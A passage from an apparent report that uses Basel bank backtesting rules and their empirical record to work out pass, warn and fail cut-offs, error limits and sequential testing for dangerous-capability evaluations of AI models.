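The yellow zone begins at the first count where the last column reaches 95%, and the red zone at the first count where it reaches 99.99%. Supervisors with more or less data are supposed to recalculate the boundaries the same way. With 125 days of data, for example, yellow would begin at three exceptions.

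### What the error table shows

An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone, although the 95% rule may seem to imply 5%. The 95.88% for five exceptions includes banks with exactly five, which are in the yellow zone. Only the 89.2% with four or fewer stay green. To keep the chance of leaving below 5%, the Committee would have had to start the yellow zone at six exceptions, which would make it 4.1%.

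The lower boundary does catch more inaccurate models, though. If yellow began at six, a model with 97% coverage would stay green 23.7% of the time instead of 12.8%.

The Committee's error table gives the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a model at each possible threshold. Converted into zones, it looks like this:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
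| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Accurate models land in the red zone only about once in several thousand backtests, but the zone also misses most of the models it should catch. A model with three times the permitted rate of exceptions reaches red only 22% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate is almost as likely to be green as to be yellow or red. The Committee openly accepted this because it thought a clear but imperfect test was better than relying purely on judgement or giving banks no incentive at all.

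### How the Committee chose the increases

The multiplier is meant to rise enough to bring a faulty model's estimate back to the 99% standard. A model with five exceptions in 250 days appears to cover only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the 99% point is about 1.13 times as far from the average as the 98% point, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.40.

The same calculation gives 3.53 for six exceptions, 3.65 for seven, 3.77 for eight, 3.88 for nine and 3.99 for ten, almost exactly the published multipliers. This close match is odd, because the Committee wrote that concern about fat tails was an important factor in choosing the increases, and fat tails would call for larger increases. Any allowance for fat tails must be mostly in the original multiplier of three.

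The calculation also treats the observed count as if it were the model's true rate of exceptions. An accurate model that has five exceptions through bad luck gets the same increase as a model that really covers 98% of days. But the increases are roughly right on average. If supervisors always apply them, the average increase is about 0.63 for a model with 97% coverage, which needs 0.71, and 0.05 for an accurate model. A penalty that grows with the evidence can therefore work tolerably well even when the test often puts a model in the wrong zone.

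### Who has to prove what

In the yellow zone, supervisors presume that the multiplier should rise, and the bank can avoid the increase only by showing that its model is sound. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but it didn't want supervisors to have to prove that a model was faulty, because the bank knows far more about its model than they do.

The bank can present evidence from backtests of each part of its trading business, which may trace the exceptions to one office or one type of product. It can also present backtests at other confidence levels. It must document and explain every exception, and supervisors worry more about a loss far above the estimate than about one just over it.

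The supervisor's response depends on what caused the exceptions. If the bank's systems recorded positions wrongly or the model calculated volatility incorrectly, the increase should apply, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model. The increase also applies if the model is only too coarse but causes more exceptions than other banks' models do. Unexpected market volatility is a better excuse, since nearly every model would have missed it. Losses from trading during the day don't show that the model is wrong, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

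In the red zone, the multiplier rises to four automatically, and the bank must start improving its model at once. The Committee allowed one departure from this rule, "only under the most extraordinary circumstances". When markets change abruptly, an accurate model can produce ten exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. Ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten with separate causes, just as solving four variants of one task is weaker evidence of ability than solving four unrelated tasks.

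National rules give regulators some discretion. The Federal Reserve's *VaR-based measure* (2014), part of the US rules, contains the same multipliers, and a bank must apply them unless its regulator tells it otherwise in writing. The Federal Reserve (2021) describes a dramatic increase in exceptions early in the COVID-19 outbreak, in March 2020. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks temporarily offset the effect of the higher multiplier.

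### The current version of the rule

The zone boundaries have not changed since 1996, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still contains the original error table. The yellow zone is now called amber. The multiplier now ranges from 1.5 to 2.0 and applies to a different measure of loss, but the largest increase is still one third.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* is stricter than the 1996 text in some ways. Supervisors "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone, whereas the earlier text let the bank argue against it. In the red zone they may also forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must count exceptions with both actual and hypothetical results, and the higher count decides the zone. Any day with a missing estimate or result counts as an exception.

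Each trading desk also has a separate test, with no middle zone. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the supervisors' standard formula. This limit is lenient. According to the Committee's error table, a desk whose estimate covers only 95% of days would stay within the limit 52% of the time. A second limit, on exceptions to a 97.5% estimate, may still catch such a desk.

Countries have been slow to adopt these rules. In June 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) noted that Canada and Japan had adopted them. The EU was due to follow in January 2027, and the United States had published a new proposal without a start date.

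### Setting each cut-off from its own level

The Basel boundaries depend only on how an accurate model behaves. They limit the chance of wrongly flagging an accurate model, but not the chance of missing a bad one. Evaluators who copied this method would use a model at the warning level in place of the accurate model. On the 60-item test, green would then be 0 to 23, yellow 24 to 31 and red 32 or more.

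A model at the danger level would land in green 4.6% of the time, about seven times as often as with a pass mark of 20. With 30 items, the same method would put the top of the green zone at 12, and a model at the danger level would land in green 18% of the time. The method misses dangerous models more often as the test gets smaller.

Factories that inspect samples of their goods use two quality levels. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a batch with the agreed acceptable share of defects. Inspectors pair it with the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch of unacceptable quality. Some plans also have three verdicts. Under a US rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, inspectors examine 228 containers. They accept the batch if they find no defects, reject it if they find three or more, and examine more containers if they find one or two.

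For a dangerous capability evaluation, the equivalent is to set the pass cut-off from the danger level and the fail cut-off from the warning level. Let *X* be the score, *d* the danger level and *w* the warning level. If evaluators accept at most a 1% chance of a missed danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the highest passing score *c* is the largest number, and the lowest failing score *f* the smallest, for which

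$$P(X \le c \mid d) \le 1\%, \qquad P(X \ge f \mid w) \le 5\%$$

With 60 items, a model at the danger level scores 20 or less 0.7% of the time and 21 or less 1.4% of the time, so the highest passing score is 20. A model at the warning level scores 24 or more 6.3% of the time and 25 or more 3.6% of the time, so the lowest failing score is 25. The Basel way of counting would have set the lowest failing score at 24, which breaks the 5% limit. A score of 0 to 20 is therefore a pass, 21 to 24 is a warn, and 25 or more is a fail.

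| True success rate | Pass | Warn | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (warning level) | 76% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% (danger level) | 0.7% | 7.1% | 92% |

The limits cover only models at or beyond the two levels, so the choice of danger level is critical. If the true danger level is 40% and the evaluators set it at 50%, the chance of missing a danger is 18% instead of 0.7%.

The warn zone is narrower than the one derived from costs, where a fail began at 29, because these limits allow more false alarms.

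### What a fail means

A fail means that the score is implausible for a model at the warning level, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has reached the danger level. A score of exactly 25 is only 2.7 times as likely from a model at 50% as from one at 30%. If these are the only two possibilities and the evaluators initially put the chance of danger at 10%, a score of 25 raises it to 23%.

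Proving danger would require a much higher cut-off. A developer could conclude with 95% confidence that a model's true success rate is above 50% only if the model scored at least 37. A model at the danger level would score that high only 4.6% of the time, and a model at 60% only 45% of the time. A developer that waited for such proof before adding safeguards would therefore miss most dangerous models near the danger level.

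A fail is also weaker evidence than a red result in a backtest. An accurate risk model reaches red about 0.03% of the time, while an AI model at the warning level fails this capability test 3.6% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the score with each fail, because scores of 25 and 45 justify very different degrees of confidence.

### Zones for smaller and larger tests

With 30 items and the same error limits, the zones are 0 to 8, 9 to 13, and 14 or more. The warn zone covers a sixth of the scale instead of a fifteenth, and 53% of models at the warning level fall in it.

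Evaluators can't keep the same percentages when the number of items changes. The pass mark of 20 out of 60 is one third, which would be 10 on a 30-item test. But a model at the danger level scores 10 or less on the shorter test 4.9% of the time, well above the 1% limit. The correct pass mark is 8, or 27%.

With 120 items, something different happens. The highest passing score is 46 and the lowest failing score is 45, so scores of 45 and 46 qualify as both. The test has become precise enough to meet both limits with a single cut-off. Evaluators could drop the warn verdict, but it would be better to use the extra precision to tighten the limits. With at most 0.1% missed dangers and 1% false alarms, the warn zone reappears:

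| Items | Limits on missed dangers and false alarms | Pass | Warn | Fail | Warns at 30% | Warns at 40% | Warns at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% and 5% | 0–8 | 9–13 | 14 or more | 53% | 62% | 28% |
| 60 | 1% and 5% | 0–20 | 21–24 | 25 or more | 20% | 38% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.1% and 1% | 0–42 | 43–48 | 49 or more | 9% | 39% | 2% |

A model at 40% gets a warn about as often on the 120-item test as on the 60-item one. This is reasonable for a model halfway between the two levels.

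All these zones are valid only if the items are independent. If the items come in families of four related items, as in the earlier example, the 60-item zones become roughly 0 to 17, 18 to 26, and 27 or more. Evaluators who ignored the correlation would set too narrow a warn zone and break both limits without realizing it.

### Other parts of the rule worth copying

The Basel rule of counting missing results against the tested party suits capability tests well, because a missing result usually makes a model look safer. Suppose the testing software crashes on three of the 60 items and the model solves 19 of the other 57. If the evaluators count the crashed items as unsolved, the model scores 19 and passes. If they follow the Basel rule and count them as solved, it scores 22 and gets a warn, which gives the developer a reason to fix the software and rerun the three items.

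Using the higher of two counts also makes sense when evaluators test a model with two sets of tools. If the model scores 19 with one and 23 with the other, evaluators should use 23, because an attacker could presumably choose the better set. This increases false alarms, since the model gets two chances to score high by luck, but a false alarm does less harm than missing a dangerous capability.

When a model scores in the warn zone, evaluators can also ask for an explanation of each success, as supervisors do for each exception. If the model scored 22 because it had seen five of the answers in training, evaluators have reason to replace those items and test again. If all its successes are in one step of an attack, the average may hide a real danger.

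### Where the analogy breaks

The biggest difference is that a bank produces a new outcome every trading day. If its estimates are too low, its losses will usually show this within a year or two. There is no such record for severe harm from AI. In the invented example of attacks on a bank's network, the government would tolerate 0.04 extra attacks a year. If the true rate were five times as high, at 0.2 a year, there would be an 82% chance of a year without any extra attacks. It would take 15 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.2, and by then the model would be long obsolete.

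In bank supervision, an exception is a real loss, and the 1% standard follows from the definition of value-at-risk. Capability evaluators count successes on test items, which are only a proxy for harm, and their 30% and 50% levels depend on judgements that no series of outcomes has confirmed. Precise error rates for a capability test measure how well it separates models at those levels, but not whether the levels are right.

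The penalties also differ. Capital requirements can be set at any level, and a multiplier that is slightly too low one quarter and too high the next can be about right on average. A developer can't make up for releasing a dangerous model by being too cautious with the next one. Graded increases make the bank test's many errors tolerable, but they wouldn't do the same for a test meant to prevent a catastrophe. This is a strong reason for such a test to have an explicit limit on missed dangers, which the Basel boundaries lack.

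Evaluators who find the warn zone too wide can write more test items, although good ones are expensive. Bank supervisors who want more data have to wait for more trading days or use older data.

Bank supervisors also had to deal with risks that leave little record, such as the sudden default of a company whose bonds a bank holds. The BIS's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* required a bank without adequate methods for capturing such risks to apply a multiplier of four to that part of its estimate, as if its model had failed a backtest, until it could show that its methods worked. Supervisors did not wait for enough exceptions to accumulate before applying the multiplier. This rule is probably a closer precedent than the three zones for AI capabilities that nobody can test well.

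## What bank data showed about the calibration of the zones

The Basel Committee derived its zone boundaries from the binomial distribution. Researchers later obtained banks' daily results and could check whether a year of exceptions is enough to judge a model, and whether exceptions occur independently.

### What a count leaves out

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed what is still the most widely used backtest. It compares the observed rate of exceptions with the promised one. If a bank has *x* exceptions in *T* days, so that the observed share is *q* = *x*/*T*, and the promised share is *α*, the statistic is

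$$2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}\right)^{T-x}\left(\frac{q}{\alpha}\right)^{x}\right]$$

The statistic is zero when the two rates match and grows as they move apart in either direction. For an accurate model, it exceeds 3.84 roughly 5% of the time. Over 250 days, six exceptions give a statistic of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so a supervisor using the 5% standard would reject a model at seven exceptions.

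The test has little power on a year of data. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports Kupiec's finding that it detects a model with 97% coverage only 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% of the time with two. (Campbell gives the threshold as eight exceptions, but 65% is the figure for seven, and eight would give 50%.) Waiting for the second year keeps a bad model in use longer.

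Kupiec's test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions. The Basel zones can't, because zero exceptions is always green.

Neither method considers when the exceptions happen. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, set out a framework that does. If the model is accurate, yesterday's exception should make today's no more likely. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the share of ordinary days followed by an exception, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of exception days followed by another, and *q* the share for all days together. With *n*<sub>01</sub> as the number of ordinary days followed by an exception, and the other counts defined in the same way, the statistic is

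$$2\ln\frac{(1-q_0)^{n_{00}}\,q_0^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-q_1)^{n_{10}}\,q_1^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-q)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,q^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

The 3.84 threshold applies here too. Suppose two banks each have four exceptions in 250 days. The statistic is about 0.1 for the bank whose exceptions are scattered and 23.5 for the bank whose exceptions fall on consecutive days. The Basel rule puts both in the green zone, although the second bank evidently didn't adjust its estimate after any of the first three exceptions. Campbell thinks four in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread out, yet only a bank with eight would have to hold more capital.

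This test covers only the previous day, so it would miss a tendency for exceptions to come a week apart. A later version, which uses the time between exceptions, detected a faulty model 46% of the time in a setting where the original detected it 28%.

The exception count also leaves out the size of the loss. A bank that loses a dollar more than its estimate and a bank that loses ten times its estimate each record one exception. Campbell tried a test that sorts days into several bands, such as the worst 1% and the next 4%, and compares the number of days in each band with the expected number. In simulations, it caught the crudest of three risk models 33% of the time, compared with 26% for Kupiec's test. It caught a common method based on past results 15% of the time, compared with 12% for Kupiec's. These gains are small, and the test still puts every loss beyond the 1% point in the same band.

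### Too cautious in calm markets

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 trading days, when accurate estimates would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

Only one of the six banks had enough exceptions to leave the green zone. Another had only three exceptions in the whole period, but its worst daily loss was about ten times its average value-at-risk.

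Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' estimates with those of a much simpler model, GARCH, which uses only a bank's past profits and losses and raises its estimate after large swings. The GARCH model had about the right number of exceptions while requiring less capital on average. When markets became turbulent in August 1998, its estimates rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own estimates changed by −20% to +30%.

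The Canadian evidence is even more one-sided. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest banks when 74 were expected, a gap too large to be due to chance. They calculated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

Some of the overstatement came from bookkeeping. Banks included fees in their daily profits but not in their risk estimates, which made exceptions rarer. They also summed the risks of separate businesses as if all would have their worst day on the same day. *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001) added that supervisors penalise too many exceptions but not too few. But banks can have reasons to report too little risk, so this evidence doesn't show that the incentives always favour caution.

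### Breached often in the crisis

The overstatement didn't protect the banks when conditions changed. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which it dates from June 2007. The next table gives the banks' exception rates, with two columns that are calculated from the paper's figures.

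| Bank | Exceptions before June 2007 | Exceptions in the crisis | Equivalent in 250 days | Largest excess over the estimate, as a multiple of the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8–9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | – | 2.7% | 7 | 2.7 |

At these rates, three of the banks would typically have been in the red zone and the other two in the yellow. But over the whole period, the exception rate was statistically indistinguishable from 1% at four of the five banks, because the quiet years and the disastrous ones averaged out. Only the test for independence, which rejected every bank's model over that period, revealed the problem.

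Within the crisis period, that test found no sign of clustering at bank 2, the worst of the five banks, because the bank's exceptions were frequent throughout. A supervisor therefore needs both tests.

The banks' estimates adjusted too slowly because they relied on one to five years of market history, which banks updated with an average lag of about a month. Daily results varied mostly within a quarter, while the estimates varied mostly over longer periods. The GARCH model still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but they weren't clustered. It also overreacted to single large losses, so it worked better as a warning than as a forecast.

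### Why years of green results said so little

A backtest compares the bank's estimate with the market conditions of the past year, so it doesn't measure how accurate the estimate would be if those conditions changed.

Suppose losses follow a bell curve and a bank's value-at-risk is twice as large as it needs to be, which is roughly what O'Brien and Szerszen found for the period before the crisis. A loss then counts as an exception only if it is at least 4.65 standard deviations from the average, so the bank has essentially no exceptions and is green every year. If daily swings triple and the value-at-risk doesn't change, the same loss is only 1.55 standard deviations from the average. The bank now has exceptions on 6% of days, or about 15 a year, which is well into the red zone. Tripling is realistic, since daily results at banks 1 and 3 varied about three times as much in the crisis as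 before it.

Ten years in the green zone before the change would not have shown the supervisor whether the model could adapt, because nothing had required it to. According to *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, the crisis showed that exceptions could not predict bank failures or distress.

*Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) gives the combined quarterly count of VAR exceptions at about three dozen US banks. The count never exceeded seven between the second quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2021, then ranged from 10 to 30 until early 2023. Accurate estimates at 34 banks would produce about 21 exceptions a quarter, so the earlier counts were at least as far from the target as the later ones, although the article treats the higher counts as a sign of strained models.

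The zone boundaries classified exception counts reasonably well, but the counts came from calm years and left out the timing and size of the exceptions. Moving the yellow boundary from five exceptions to four would have flagged more models that were accurate and still missed the banks that had no exceptions before 2007.

### A second test with its own amber zone

Later revisions mostly added information and left the bank-wide boundaries unchanged. Under rules that took effect in 2013, banks had to exclude fees and similar income from the results they use for backtesting. The Basel Committee then added a profit-and-loss attribution test, and it also added limits for each trading desk so that a good year at one desk can't hide a bad model at another.

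The attribution test compares how the risk model and the bank's own pricing system value a desk's positions. Each day the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss with each, on unchanged positions. If the pricing system shows a loss of $2 million and the risk model shows no profit or loss, the model is probably leaving out something that affects the price. Every trading day provides a useful comparison, whereas a backtest of an accurate model depends on two or three exceptions a year.

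In the 2016 version, a desk failed if, in four or more months of a year, the gap between the two figures was too large relative to the desk's ordinary swings in profit and loss. This penalized well-hedged desks because their profits and losses nearly cancel out, so even a trivial gap looks large by comparison.

In 2018 the Committee proposed two different measures, each with a green, an amber and a red zone. One is the rank correlation, which is 1 if both systems put the days in the same order from worst to best. The other is the largest distance between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. After consultation, the Committee loosened the cut-offs:

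| | Green requires | Red if |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Correlation of at least 0.825 and distance of at most 0.083 | Correlation below 0.75 or distance above 0.095 |
| 2019 standard | Correlation of at least 0.80 and distance of at most 0.09 | Correlation below 0.70 or distance above 0.12 |

An amber desk may keep its model but needs extra capital, and a red desk must use the supervisors' standard formula.

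The proposed amber zone for distance was very narrow. If two sets of 250 results came independently from the same distribution, the distance between them would exceed 0.095 about 21% of the time and 0.12 only 5.5% of the time. The bank's two sets cover the same days, so a sound desk should exceed these distances less often. Far fewer desks would therefore fail through bad luck with the looser cut-off of 0.12.

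However, the attribution test would not have prevented the failures of 2007, because a risk model can value today's positions perfectly and still underestimate how much prices will move tomorrow.

In 2026 the test still doesn't determine capital in the EU, the UK or the United States, where banks still face the multipliers of the 1990s. RegAlert's *Final Report on Draft Implementing Technical Standards Amending Benchmarking of Internal Models* (2025) records that the EU's banking authority chose to collect only standard-formula data on market risk for its 2026 comparison of banks because the new rules were postponed. British regulators proposed in July 2025 to start applying the rules in January 2027, like the EU, but to leave the part on banks' own models until 2028.

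### Relief for exceptions in a market shock

In March 2020 the pandemic caused exceptions at many banks at once, and supervisors had to decide whether to count them.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, let the multiplier rise but allowed banks to cut another capital charge by the same amount. In an example from the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), a bank goes from four exceptions to ten. Its main requirement rises from 1,000 to 1,333, and a separate charge for risks outside the model falls from 400 to 67, so the total stays at 1,400. The separate charge could not fall below zero, so a bank that started with a charge of only 200 would still have needed 133 more in capital.

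Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, chose a simpler method. In *Exemptions for supervised institutions due to the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), it froze the exception count used to set the multiplier at its 1 February level until 1 July. Banks still had to report every new exception and analyse its causes within a month, including whether it would still have occurred after the model's regular update. FINMA could still count an exception if the analysis pointed to a fault.

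The British scheme ended on 30 September 2020 because an EU amendment had replaced it (PRA, *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020). The amendment let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

FINMA argued for relief because the higher multiplier is meant to make banks repair bad models, while most of the exceptions in 2020 came from a sudden rise in volatility. Penalizing banks for them would raise capital requirements during a slump, when banks can least afford it and may respond by selling assets or lending less. Bank risk managers similarly considered the penalties unjust after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR*.

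The argument against relief is that it suspends the test during a shock, the one time when supervisors can learn much about how well models adapt. Market conditions also can't fully explain the exceptions, because in the same crisis one bank in O'Brien and Szerszen's study had exceptions on 2.7% of days and another on 10%.

If volatility doubles overnight, an estimate that was accurate the day before will produce exceptions on about 12% of days. A model that adjusts after a month of trading will have had two or three exceptions by then, and one that never adjusts will have about 30 in a year. It is reasonable to excuse the first few, since almost no model could have avoided them. The rest result from the model's failure to adjust, even though the market caused the original jump. FINMA comes closest to making this distinction when it asks whether exceptions persist after an update. A blanket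 two-year exemption would excuse both kinds.

The EU has since written a general rule that lets supervisors allow a desk to keep its model in extraordinary circumstances, despite a failed backtest or attribution test. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has announced the final draft (EBA, 2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final draft RTS on conditions and indicators* (2024), the EBA itself must determine that such circumstances exist. Only cross-border market stress or a lasting change in how markets behave can qualify, and only if it affects the validity of the test results. According to the consultancy Zanders, the Basel Committee has suggested allowing this exception only if the bank updates the model to handle the stress, but has not said what evidence a bank should provide.

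### Looking for clusters among the successes

Evaluators can apply Christoffersen's idea to test items by checking whether success on one item makes success on a related one more likely. Suppose the 60 items consist of 15 families of four, and a model solves every item in five families and none in the others. It scores 20, which is a pass. If the items were independent, a model with that score would fully solve only 0.15 families on average, so fully solving five is strong evidence that the items are not independent.

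In this extreme case, the test contains 15 pieces of information instead of 60. A model at the danger level would solve five families or fewer 15% of the time, while the evaluators thought their chance of missing the danger was 0.7%. To keep that chance below 1%, they would have to lower the pass mark to two families.

Weaker clustering is hard to detect with one model and 60 items, just as it is often hard to identify a bad risk model from a year of exceptions. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume independence because they found no clusters. They should set the cut-offs using the correlation measured on earlier models and look for clusters as an additional check.

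### Recording severity as well as the count

A score of 18 could come from 18 minor steps, or from 13 minor steps and five complete attacks. The total is the same either way, just as the bank test counts a small loss the same as an enormous one.

One remedy is a separate rule for the most serious items. Suppose five of the 60 items each require a complete attack, and solving any one of them triggers at least a warn. If a harmless model has a 2% chance of solving each of them and a dangerous one has a 20% chance, the rule flags 10% of harmless models and 67% of dangerous ones. A 10% false alarm rate is too high for an automatic fail but acceptable for a warn, which leads to a closer look at what the model did. The rule would catch a model that is mediocre on average but can occasionally carry out an entire attack.

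Evaluators should write the rule before the test and include its false alarms when they calculate the overall error rates. Otherwise they could find something alarming in almost any set of results.

### Testing under the conditions of use

A developer whose model passes the same test every quarter, with the same tools and computing budget, is like a bank with a run of green results. Each pass adds evidence about what the model can do under those conditions, but not about what it could do with better software or a larger budget.

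A model that solves 20 of 60 items is only 0.7 in log-odds below the danger level of 50%. Turning on a reasoning mode gave one of Shanghai AI Lab's models a gain of twice that size on a hacking test.

O'Brien and Szerszen suggest that banks supplement their daily estimates with stress exercises, which assume market conditions worse than those in the recent record. Evaluators can do the same by rerunning the test with a much larger budget, the best available tools and several attempts per item, and basing the verdict on the higher score. If they can't rerun the full set, even 20 items would show whether the score is stable or jumps when conditions change.

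The Canadian banks' two exceptions in 7,354 days suggest that a result can be too good. The Basel zones have no lower boundary to prompt a review of such results, but a capability test should have one. Scores close to zero for every model may mean that the items are too hard to give any warning. If one model scores far below its predecessor, the evaluators should look for refusals or broken software before they record a pass.

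### A rule for shocks, written in advance

Capability tests will have shocks too. Someone may publish a technique that raises every model's score in the same week, or the answers may leak online. A developer with a release scheduled would then have strong reasons to argue that the results shouldn't count.

Several details of the bank rules are worth copying. Under the EU rule, an outside body decides whether a shock has occurred. In Switzerland, recording continues and each unexpected result needs an explanation within a month. In Britain, the relief has a baseline date and a scheduled review.

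Bank supervisors excused exceptions caused by a change in the world and counted those caused by a faulty model, but capability evaluators should do nearly the opposite. If scores rise because someone has found a better way to use the models, the danger has risen too, since attackers can use the same method, and every resulting fail should stand. Evaluators have reason to set a result aside only when the measurement is faulty, as with leaked answers or a broken grader. Even then, the developer should treat the model as a warn until the evaluators have replaced the affected items and rerun the test.

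## Testing in stages and re-testing new versions

The error rates calculated so far apply to a single check of the results, on a number of items fixed in advance. But a bank repeats its backtest every quarter, a developer tests each new version of its model, and an evaluator may check the score after every item.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Suppose evaluators check the score on the 60-item test after every ten items, and stop and fail the model the first time it reaches a cut-off. They set each cut-off so that a model at the warning level, with a true success rate of 30%, would fail less than 5% of the time if that check were the only one. The cut-offs are 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20, 14 out of 30, 18 out of 40, 21 out of 50 and 25 out of 60. With all six checks, the same model fails 12% of the time.

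The error rate grows because a lucky streak at any check ends the test, and otherwise the test continues with more items. With an unlimited supply of items and a check after each one, even a model exactly at the warning level would eventually fail. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this repeated checking "peeking" and points out that it invalidates confidence intervals as well as significance tests.

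Evaluators who respond to a warn by adding items can peek at the results without realizing it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that gives AI agents a pass, fail or inconclusive verdict based on their success rate, where higher is better. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is inconclusive after 50 trials and after 100, and passes after 200. Those verdicts are valid if each comes from a separate test, but an evaluator who keeps extending one test until the confidence interval is above 85% has checked the results three times, and the stated 95% confidence no longer applies.

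### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the classic remedy, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio from the cost calculation after each item. This ratio is the probability of the results so far at the danger level divided by their probability at the warning level. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

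The evaluators fail the model when the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, pass it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise give it another item. If they want a false-alarm rate of *α* and a missed-danger rate of *β*, the boundaries are

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

If the test allows a 5% rate of false alarms and a 1% rate of missed dangers, *A* is 19.8 and *B* is 1/95. A model that solves the first six items then fails without further testing, and a model that misses the first 14 passes.

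These boundaries limit both error rates. Every sequence of results that ends in a fail is at least *A* times as likely at 50% as at 30%, so the total chance of a fail is also at least *A* times as high at 50%. The chance at 50% can't exceed 1, so the chance at 30%, which is the false-alarm rate, can't exceed 1/*A*, or 5.05%. By the same argument, the missed-danger rate can't exceed *B*, or 1.05%. The actual rates are usually a bit lower because the ratio moves in jumps and tends to land beyond a boundary instead of exactly on it.

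The average length of the test is roughly the average log of the ratio at the end, divided by the average change in that log per item:

$$E[N] \approx \frac{P(\text{pass})\ln B + P(\text{fail})\ln A}{p\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + (1-p)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}}$$

The sequential test needs an average of about 51 items if the true rate is 30% (−4.18 divided by −0.082) and about 33 if it is 50% (2.91 divided by 0.087). A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs about 92. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer items on average at either rate.

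Models between the two levels take longer to test. At a 40% success rate, the evidence from successes and failures nearly cancels out, so the test needs about 78 items on average and sometimes far more than 92.

### When the 60 items run out

The running example has only 60 items. If the ratio is still between the boundaries when they run out, the verdict is a warn. In terms of scores, the boundaries are:

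| Items so far | Pass at or below | Fail at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 14 | 24 |
| 60 | 18 | 28 |

Counting every possible path between these boundaries gives the following results:

| True success rate | Pass | Warn | Fail | Average items used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 31% | 3.4% | 44 |
| 40% | 13% | 53% | 34% | 48 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 14% | 85% | 32 |

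Both error limits hold, but stopping early gives more models a warn. With the fixed zones of 0–20, 21–24 and 25 or more, only 20% of models with a true success rate of 30% and 7% of those with a rate of 50% got a warn. Wald's boundaries assume that more items will always be available, so they require stronger evidence at item 60 than a test that ends there.

A sequential test saves little if the main expense is writing the items, since the evaluators have to write all 60 anyway. It is more useful when each item takes hours of expert marking or an expensive run by an AI agent.

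Koning and van Meer (2025) show in *Anytime Validity is Free* how to monitor a test continuously without losing any of its final power. Their method keeps the ordinary fixed-sample test and tracks the chance that it will end in the verdict of interest if the hypothesis being tested is true. In one example with 100 observations, the fixed-sample test detects a real effect 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the usual sequential test.

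A model passes the 60-item test if it solves 20 items or fewer. The chance that a model at the danger level would pass, given its score so far, starts at 0.7%. If the model has solved only 8 of the first 40 items, that chance rises to 87%, because a model at the danger level would pass by solving 12 or fewer of the remaining 20. If the software breaks and the test has to stop there, the model hasn't yet passed. But the evaluators can use 87% as the permitted missed-danger rate for a follow-up test on fresh items, and the overall rate will still be at most 0.7%.

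Under an older rule, which Koning and van Meer trace to 1982, evaluators stop testing as soon as the tracked chance reaches a chosen level. If they pass a model when that chance reaches 90%, the missed-danger rate rises to at most 0.7% divided by 0.9, or just under 0.8%. After 40 items, a score of 7 would be low enough to pass.

### Planned interim looks

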